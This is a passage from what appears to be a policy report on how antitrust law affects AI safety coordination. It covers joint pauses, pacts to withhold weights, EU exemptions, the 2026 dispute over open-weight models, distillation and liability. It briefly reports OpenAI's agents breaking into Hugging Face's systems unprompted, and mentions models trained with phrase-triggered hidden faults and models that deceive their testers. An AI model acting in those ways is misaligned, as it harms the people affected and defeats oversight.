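Developers can also share test results. Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and a report that a model has learned to deceive its testers reveals little about prices. Sharing results for unreleased models is riskier because they can reveal release dates. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Felstead expects most joint safety work to survive a legal challenge. Miller, a practising lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than they seem to think.

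Even so, the companies have been cautious. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he testified that, because of antitrust concerns, members had been careful about even discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. It is hard to know how much of this caution is due to the law, since rivals also have commercial reasons to keep secrets.

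The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives a common testing standard some protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to bodies that set technical standards. If these ventures and bodies notify the authorities, the act can also limit a successful plaintiff to its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. For standards, however, the act protects the body that sets them, not the companies that take part in it.

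The content of the standard matters more. Developers of open and closed models can both test whether their models help people make a virus. But if the standard also requires developers to be able to cut off users' access, no open-weight model can meet it, however harmless it is.

#### An agreement not to publish weights

No court has decided whether developers may agree to keep private the weights of any model above a capability threshold, so only the general rules can be applied. Suppose the US developers most likely to publish weights all agree not to do so for models that score above a set level on a test of biological knowledge. They would argue that they have limited only how they sell these models, since anyone could still pay for access. A plaintiff would answer that weights are a separate product and that the agreement has ended their supply above the threshold. Hosts could no longer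 undercut the developer, and a hospital could no longer run the model on its own machines. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument, and if the court agreed, it could apply the per se rule.

The closest published analysis, in Just Security, warned that if US companies agree to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, the agreement could resemble an output restraint and so be illegal per se. An agreement to withhold weights would be less restrictive in that everyone could still buy access to the models, but more restrictive if it had no end date.

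The developers' best hope would be to tie the promise to a joint project, because courts are more lenient towards a restriction that a legitimate joint venture needs in order to work. If several developers ran a testing laboratory together, they could argue that none of them should publish a model until the laboratory had finished testing it. That argument would justify a delay of some weeks, but not a permanent ban.

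Such a pact also harms competition least where it improves safety least. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other not to publish the weights of their best models, buyers would lose very little, because neither company publishes them now. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek joined, the public might be much safer, but buyers would lose most of the strongest models they can run themselves.

#### An agreement to pause

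*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a possible joint pause. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers are told of the result and stop work on similar models too. Researchers then study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place. Everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, which Felstead assesses under US law.

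| Version | What developers promise | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing. Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They promise one another to stop when any of their models fails | High risk of per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises a shared auditor to stop when its own or another developer's model fails | Risky, with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
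| Legal requirement | Nothing. A law or regulation makes them stop | No violation |

Using a shared auditor does not rule out a finding that the developers agreed with one another. Each developer signs a separate contract, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work, and courts have found conspiracies among companies that never dealt with one another directly. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same demands in a letter that named all eight, and the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's inference that the distributors had agreed among themselves. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would at least give developers an argument.

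Proof is a harder problem for developers. A pause works only if they commit to it, tell one another about failures, check compliance and punish cheating. Felstead observes that these features also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be harder to attack in court, but developers could break it much more easily.

A lawsuit is already testing some of this. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Almost all their evidence is public. Dario Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI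 would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and it doesn't need to if the court follows the engineers' case. The plaintiffs must prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not merely that they worked together on safety or lobbied for a slowdown, which rivals may lawfully do together. They must also show that the agreement harmed customers, which means comparing today's models with better ones that were never built. No ruling had been reported by early December.

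### Guidance, a bill and the White House accord

In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaborations between competitors. These explained how the agencies would analyse a joint project and set out "safety zones" for small ones, generally those whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, so they would have been little use to developers planning a pause. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect newer case law. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them.

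The agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026. Just Security lists the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute among those that asked for guidance on AI security. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July. There was no sign of a result by November 17, when the Chamber, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on safety agreements. Bologa reports that most of them opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, including prompt answers to companies that ask the agencies about a specific plan. One expert objected to any weighing of safety against competition, saying that the engineers' case arguably forbids it, that the agencies have no expertise in it, and that they would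 soon face requests to weigh other social aims too.

Guidance from the agencies would reassure developers, but it would not protect them from every lawsuit. Even if the agencies promised not to sue, consumers still could, as four already have, and state attorneys general don't have to follow federal policy. Cybersecurity companies had the same difficulty. In April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust should not get in the way of sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption.

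Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a similar bill for AI on July 23, 2026. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information about six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would also protect joint delays in developing or releasing a model. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. The department could still ask a court to stop them. People who advised the bill's sponsors wrote in Just Security that they expect these safeguards to make abuse very unlikely. An agreement to delay publishing weights might well qualify for protection, but a permanent refusal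 to publish them is harder to describe as a delay.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Each company would adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to review the reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcing it.

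None of the press accounts mentions an antitrust waiver, and the steps they describe hardly need one, because each company audits itself and doesn't promise its rivals to limit what it builds. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". If that came to mean vetoing one another's releases, the president's approval would not protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court ruled that officials can't grant immunity by tolerating a scheme.

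### What Article 101(3) allows

EU law has no exact equivalent of the per se rule. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement from the general ban on restricting competition if it meets four conditions. The agreement has to improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers have to get a fair share of the benefit. The agreement can't include restrictions it doesn't need, and it can't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The companies have to prove that it meets all four conditions.

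The European Commission has used this provision to approve an agreement to stop selling a product, partly because the agreement would benefit people other than the buyers. In the late 1990s, washing machine makers with over 90% of European sales agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient machines. Buyers would pay more for a machine but save on electricity. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were worth more than seven times the extra cost. This is the nearest European parallel to an agreement on dangerous models. Under the engineers' case, a US court could not have counted the environmental benefits.

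The Commission's current guidelines, from 2023, are stricter. Under their chapter on sustainability agreements, benefits to society count only if the buyers who bear the cost are among the people who benefit, and only the buyers' share is counted. The pact that costs buyers $50 million and prevents $500 million of harm could pass if buyers of AI services make up a fifth of the people it protects, since their share of the benefit would be $100 million. If they make up a twentieth, their share is $25 million and the pact fails. The developers might do quite well on this test, because so many people now pay for AI in one way or another.

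It is less certain that AI safety counts as sustainability at all. The guidelines' open-ended list of examples includes pollution, human rights and animal welfare, but not AI disasters. Developers would also struggle to produce the numbers, because nobody can measure the chance of an epidemic as confidently as the washing machine makers could measure each machine's electricity use. The EU's automatic exemption for some joint research would not help much either. Felstead quotes the reasoning that such research can be expected to bring consumers benefits like "a quicker launch" of new products, whereas a pause is meant to delay launches.

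A pact also has to produce the benefit claimed for it. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority examined a plan by electricity producers to close five old coal plants early. It estimated that customers would pay about €75 million a year more and get cleaner air worth about €30 million. It gave no credit for lower carbon emissions, because other companies could use the emission permits that the plants no longer needed. An authority could likewise give no credit for safety to a pact to withhold weights if a developer outside the pact was about to publish a similar model.

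### When safety is a cover for collusion

Enforcers and critics have been suspicious of the developers' requests for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the requests a ruse. Companies in other industries have given people good reason to be wary.

In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires in buildings, faced competition from cheaper plastic conduit. The National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many governments adopted as law. The steel companies argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The fumes may have been a real concern, but the people counting the votes could not tell which were cast for safety and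 which out of self-interest. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the largest maker of steel conduit was not immune from antitrust liability.

Open-weight developers are in a similar position to the makers of plastic conduit. An agreement between closed developers to slow down would not by itself hurt open-weight developers, and would probably win them customers. But an agreement becomes dangerous when its members control something that outsiders need. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models and also rent out the computers that run other developers' models. If they agreed not to host any model that failed their standard, and the standard required control over users, they could shut every open-weight model out of much of the cloud and say, perhaps sincerely, that they had done it for safety.

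Coordination against distillation raises the same problem, because slowing open-weight rivals is part of its purpose. A longer lag between closed and open-weight models would help defenders, but it would also give closed developers more time without cheaper rivals. The Schiff and Banks bill would require companies to act only to reduce the listed risks, but a company that acts for safety and also expects to profit will find it hard to prove that profit was not a motive.

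Agreements between competitors can also slow the work that makes a product safer. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. On the government's account, more competition would have helped the bystanders who breathed the fumes. An exemption for "slowing AI development" could protect a similar agreement not to spend money on better safeguards, unless the exemption distinguished between slowing dangerous abilities and slowing everything.

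### Why a duty set by statute is safer

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. If a law required developers to stop work when a model crossed a set threshold, they would be stopping to comply with the law, and there would be no agreement for section 1 to forbid. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to rents in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Landlords would break the law by agreeing among themselves on what rent to charge, but they made no such agreement by obeying a maximum set by the city.

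A statute would also overcome the objection that defeated the engineers. Congress chose competition as the general policy and can choose a different policy for a particular danger, weighing harm to bystanders in a way that a court can't. A statute can bind developers that would never join a voluntary pact, if US law reaches them. It can also set a threshold that applies equally to open and closed models, instead of leaving closed developers to set one for their rivals.

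A statutory threshold would still leave some antitrust risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning the exhaust of diesel cars. All three had the technology to do better than EU emission limits required, but they agreed not to compete on doing so. AI developers could likewise break the law by agreeing to do no more than the statutory minimum. A developer that thought the threshold too high could still withhold the weights of a less capable model, as long as it decided alone.

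## Safety and security rules that also protect incumbents

A statute can take account of harm to bystanders, but companies can also lobby for a statute that would profit them. The result may be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves some of the companies in an industry instead of the public. In the classic account, a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often welcome regulation because it can keep out competitors. Part of his evidence was that US states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits on trucks where trucks threatened the railways more.

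### Why antitrust law allows joint lobbying

In the 1950s, railways in the eastern United States paid for a publicity campaign that accused heavy trucks of wrecking roads and endangering drivers. The governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry more, and the truckers sued the railways under the Sherman Act. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court sided with the railways, even though they had wanted to damage the truckers' business. The Court reasoned that legislators need to hear from the people a law would affect, and it would not assume that Congress had meant to restrict the right to petition the government. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it added that joint lobbying of officials is lawful "even though intended to eliminate competition".

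The antitrust immunity for lobbying doesn't cover a sham, such as filing baseless objections just to delay a rival's permit. Nor did it cover a steel conduit maker that packed a private association's vote. But OpenAI and Anthropic can lawfully lobby Congress together to restrict their rivals' models, and Nvidia and Microsoft can lawfully lobby together against those restrictions, as long as the companies don't also agree on how to compete with one another. Antitrust law therefore does little to prevent regulatory capture.

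Legislators can't prevent it just by asking who supports a rule. The railways' motives had no effect on how much damage a heavy truck did to a road. The economist Bruce Yandle made a similar point in 1983 about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally when the shops were shut. A rule can protect the public even if a selfish company supports it, and a sincere official can write one that only removes a competitor. Motive is a good reason to check a supporter's claims, but the rule's effect depends on who bears its costs and which danger it reduces.

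### The dispute of July 2026

US officials had considered restricting Chinese open-weight models before. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have required a licence for US access to them. It also drafted rules against their models under its supply-chain powers. Security agencies considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all these plans. In June 2026 a panel of agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting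 DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

In mid-July, Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning open models. On July 19 David Sacks wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day Axios reported that momentum for a ban was growing. An anonymous source close to the administration said that every three to five months, leading developers or their allies had proposed such a ban. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's current and former advisers were divided, with some wanting to leave the matter to the market.

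On July 22 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's public statement was milder. A spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national system to evaluate new models quickly.

Officials then drew a distinction between openness and copying. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" and accused Moonshot of it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for Chinese firms that committed theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes this distinction as a way to act against Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

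The industry letter opposing restrictions came out on July 24 with 25 signers, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. The marketing news site PPC Land gives 77 signers for July 24, but its list includes both companies, so it must be a later count.

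Anthropic replied on July 27 by demanding chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The tests would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. They would have to cover China to work, and Amodei thought China might agree because it too wants to prevent biological attacks.

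Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Two days later, Masnick (2026) argued in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic's proposals would take away much of what makes open models useful. Masnick compared the best open-weight models to Linux and warned that if the US restricted them, developers elsewhere would build the next generation of software on foreign models.

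### What each side stood to gain

Anthropic's best argument was that any safety test has to come before release, because nobody can withdraw published weights. The signers' best argument was that a ban would stop law-abiding users such as hospitals but not criminals, who would keep the file. Amodei made the same argument about business use, and both sides wanted targeted legal measures against unlawful copying of closed models, so they disagreed less than the publicity suggested. They disagreed mainly about whether openness makes AI safer.

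Hugging Face had just benefited from using an open-weight model. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, it tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards couldn't tell investigators from attackers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, went through more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. GLM-5.2 had refused almost nothing in CAISI's hacking tests, and this lack of refusals, which can help attackers, also helped Hugging Face investigate the attack.

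Anthropic sells access to closed models and has not published an open-weight one, so it stood to gain from anything that held back open-weight developers.

The signers had just as much at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers, so they can earn money from an open model no matter who developed it. In Microsoft's copy of the letter, the signers also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, which some of the signers could supply. Other signers use open models, and a ban would have raised their costs. DoorDash sends some of its internal tasks to Kimi, and SpaceX bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which had built one of its models on a version of Kimi.

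### What the government did next

In August the White House finalized the terms under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models to it for review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed developers more than Chinese competition.

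As of November 20 the US government had not restricted Chinese models or punished their developers. It was considering a rule that would make US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Two Republican House committee chairs were also investigating companies that use Chinese models. In mid-November the administration restricted remote access to advanced US chips, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The restriction brought the administration closer to Anthropic's position on chips.

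If the closed developers had captured the government, they gained little from it. The only leading models that the government forced off the market in 2026 were Anthropic's closed models, in June. Stan's and Axios' accounts suggest that fears of stifling innovation and angering Beijing shaped policy more than the closed developers did.

### A ban on business use of foreign open models

A ban on Chinese models would mainly burden US companies that use them for their low price. Chinese models were the three most used on OpenRouter in October. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers, and so would US developers of open-weight models, such as Nvidia and Reflection AI.

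A ban would do almost nothing about misuse, as Amodei said. It would also be hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. A ban could do more about hidden faults and dependence. A developer could train a model to behave badly when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and running the model on American machines would not remove that fault. Dependence is a smaller problem than with a closed service because users keep their copies, but those copies will become outdated. Uren reports that Beijing is considering export controls on its own developers' open-weight models, so US companies might one day lose access to new versions.

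Congress is considering narrower restrictions on government purchases. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals from that autumn. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models from ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, or models substantially derived from theirs. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would apply a similar ban across the federal government and also cover software built on the models.

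These rules are better matched to the risk, since a hidden fault could do more harm in a military network than in a holiday booking system. They would still favour larger suppliers, because a big software company can maintain separate versions of its product for government and other customers, while a start-up that built on Kimi might have to choose between cheap AI and government customers.

A duty to disclose the use of Chinese models would cost less and leave the choice to customers. Reuters' sources said the aim was to discourage companies from using these models, so the rule might reduce competition by making companies embarrassed to use them. It would be easier to defend if it covered every supplier's models and required companies to disclose what they had done to check them.

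### A crackdown on distillation

Companies routinely use distillation to train small models on the outputs of their own large ones. Disputes begin when the outputs come from a competitor's model. For years, the main closed developers' terms have forbidden customers to use their services to build competing models. These terms protect the developer's investment in research, but they also stop customers from becoming rivals. Anthropic may not object if a law firm trains a small model on Claude's answers to check its own contracts, but the firm may breach the terms if it sells that model to other firms.

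A developer can also build such limits into the model. In June 2026 Anthropic reversed its position on limits on AI development work in Claude Fable 5. Such a limit could slow dangerous research, and Anthropic's safety policy treats a model that could replace its research staff as a serious risk. But the limit would also deny other developers a very good tool for building competing models, while Anthropic could still use it.

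Bessent called unauthorised distillation theft. Masnick called that "nonsense". He argued that a model that learns from another model's answers is much like one that learns from books, and that Anthropic itself had to pay authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that learning from outputs is always theft. It is weaker when a company agrees to a contract and then opens thousands of fake accounts to get around it. That conduct is better described as breach of contract and deception, and US courts find it hard to enforce a judgment against a company in China.

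Nobody has published proof of how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Masnick doubted that Moonshot could have copied Fable 5, which had been available for only a short time. Uren reports that even Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance. If Masnick and Ball are right, a crackdown on distillation would lengthen the lag less than Anthropic hopes.

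Developers can do much without a new law. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic said its defences had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. It had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, limited suspicious accounts' access, and banned tens of thousands of them. It put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, a million honest accounts would still produce up to 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic also acknowledged that the measures cost it revenue and could disrupt honest customers' work.

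These defences mainly burden the people who copy, and Anthropic pays for them. Sanctions are less targeted, because they could stop US companies from using anything a listed developer makes, including models it trained honestly. An official would also have to decide which models were trained honestly, relying largely on evidence from the accused developer's competitors. That evidence would therefore need an independent check before sanctions took effect.

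### Testing before release

Compulsory testing is the only one of these four measures that directly checks for dangerous abilities before anyone can download the model. It would burden every developer it covered, but it would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue because a test costs about the same regardless of the developer's size. A $10 million test would take 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a developer that earns $5 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. This is a good reason to exempt developers of weak models, but not to exempt small developers of dangerous models.

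The companies don't agree on how strict the tests should be. On July 21 OpenAI endorsed a safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic had earlier endorsed a stricter version, which required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue developers that didn't comply.

A requirement to keep control of a model after release burdens open-weight developers much more than a requirement to test it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). No developer can do this to a copy on a stranger's computer. A duty covering every copy would in effect ban powerful open-weight models, while one covering only the copies a developer runs would not affect the rest. Nobel and colleagues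 similarly argue that, after release, open-weight developers could not have met the duties in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

#### The EU's relief for open models

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use.

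The relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it is open. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model also doesn't qualify for the relief if its licence excludes some users or charges for use. Ergo probably doesn't qualify, because larger companies need a separate agreement to sell access to it.

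The calculation limit can miss capable models. A common estimate of the calculations used in training is six times the number of weights a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion weights per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the limit. Distillation can reduce the calculations further. The Commission can still designate a model below the limit if its abilities justify it.

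In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment. The amendments would not change the relief for open models or the 10^25 limit.

#### The bills before Congress

Three main bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

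| Bill | Who would test | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

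Approval before release can work equally well for open and closed models, but an emergency order after release works only for closed ones. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could shut down a dangerous closed model, but it could stop an open one only if it learned of the danger before publication. At the current lag, open-weight developers could catch up with today's best closed models in a fraction of that time.

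Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification". A developer that had offered the model only as a closed service would then have to publish a new report on the model's risks before releasing the weights. This would help a regulator notice when people gain unguarded access to a previously guarded ability.

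The July text also defines catastrophic risk as acceptable only if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. Cheaper AI could presumably count as a benefit, so an auditor might have to weigh it against catastrophic risk, a comparison that competition agencies have avoided. The text does not count dangerous information that people can already find in much the same form, unless the only source is another general-purpose model. That exception should make it harder for developers to excuse each release by pointing to the last one. Another clause weakens the exception by covering only help with weapons "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that an earlier open-weight model had made the help public.

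The act's thresholds favour small developers, the opposite of what we would expect from a law written to protect the largest ones. The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, about thirty times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. Independent assessments are compulsory only for developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A well-funded open-weight developer that spent less could publish an equally dangerous model without an assessment. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

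Companies can also lobby for weaker laws. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. As Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft would have let testers certify themselves, required the Commerce Department to go to court to block a model, and overridden several state laws. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concerns about safety. Anthropic said it would revise the part on state laws. The draft would have protected Anthropic from a government that had already taken two of its models off the market, but it would not have done much to keep out rivals.

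### Developer liability

Under current US law, publishing weights may carry less liability risk than keeping control of them. Nobel and colleagues explain that open licences nearly always disclaim liability, that courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses, and that a developer can argue it no longer controls what users do. A closed developer that keeps records of its tests gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

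The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits a case like the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack the company, better than it fits deliberate misuse. If a criminal removes a model's safeguards and tells it to attack a hospital, the criminal intends the attack. Legislators would have to specify in the final wording whose intention counts, and whether a developer is responsible for a model that somebody else has altered.

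Liability would make developers pay some of the costs that now fall on bystanders. But Nobel and colleagues warn that small teams can't afford lawsuits, so a badly designed rule could drive them out and help the incumbents. For rare disasters, however, liability deters small companies less than large ones. If a release has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million. A company rich enough to pay in full faces that whole expected bill. A start-up with $100 million can't lose more than it owns, so its expected bill is only $100,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow the difference if insurers could estimate the risk.

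Making hosts liable, as the White House considered in 2025, would give injured people an American company to sue. Hosts can watch for misuse on their own machines, so they could prevent some of the harm, but they can't control copies that criminals run themselves. A large cloud company could also bear the legal risk more easily than a small host. If small hosts stopped offering open models, buyers would lose much of the competition that keeps those models cheap.

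## Tests for telling good competition from bad

A rule on testing, liability or distillation can protect the public, the incumbents or both, so officials need a way to tell when competition from open weights is worth restricting. As of early December 2026, no competition authority or AI safety body has adopted a test for this. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, Axios pointed out that the US didn't yet have detailed safety standards for its own models. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, notes that many regulatory frameworks don't yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, although the EU AI Act does.

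### Four possible tests

Court decisions, policy papers and companies' release policies suggest four tests. Under the first, which we can call the bystander test, competition is bad if it harms people outside the market. Harm to buyers also counts, as it does in competition law, but rivals' losses don't, because competition is supposed to take customers from them. A regulator would list everyone other than competitors who ends up worse off. Almost any useful product harms some outsider, so the regulator would also have to estimate how much.

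The rivalry test depends on what companies compete on. Competition on price, reliability or how well a model suits the customer's work is beneficial. A race to be first with a new ability is harmful if developers win it by testing less. For example, a developer might test one model for ten weeks, the next for eight and the next for five, with each cut following a rival's launch. An agency couldn't detect this from prices, so it would need the developer's internal records.

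The added-risk test compares what people can do with the new model to what they could already do without it. The result depends heavily on which existing models and safeguards the regulator uses as the baseline.

Under the milder-rule test, a restriction fails if a less restrictive one would make people just as safe. US courts apply a similar test under the rule of reason, and EU law has a comparable condition in Article 101(3) TFEU. But the test can't show whether a danger is worth preventing, so a regulator would have to combine it with another test.

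### NTIA's cycle of evidence and action

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights, but didn't rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government repeatedly collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses in advance.

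NTIA gives the example of an amateur who wants to make a weapon. Officials would choose a response using two indicators together. The first is how much training a person needs before a model can help them make the weapon, on a four-step scale from a doctorate to an average adult's education. The second is where they can get the materials, which ranges from licensed suppliers to a local shop. If a model helped amateurs but only licensed suppliers sold the materials, stricter checks on those suppliers might work better than restricting the model.

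NTIA calls the lag between closed and open-weight models the "policymaking runway". Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, officials have until an open-weight model matches it to decide what to do. The current lag in general ability is about three months. A new law usually takes much longer, so the government would need to already have the power to act. NTIA mentioned export control law as a possible source of this power but didn't examine it in detail. There may also be a constitutional obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

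Under NTIA's plan, the government would consider intervening when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. No other US agency has come as close to a test that weighs both. The word "substantially" tilts the test toward openness. If a release brought benefits worth $100 million and expected harm of $110 million, the government would presumably leave it alone. That is sensible when the estimates are rough and the harm is reversible. It is harder to defend for a dangerous model, because officials can't recall the weights once they are released, whereas they could later lift a restriction that proved mistaken.

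### Releasing a model in stages

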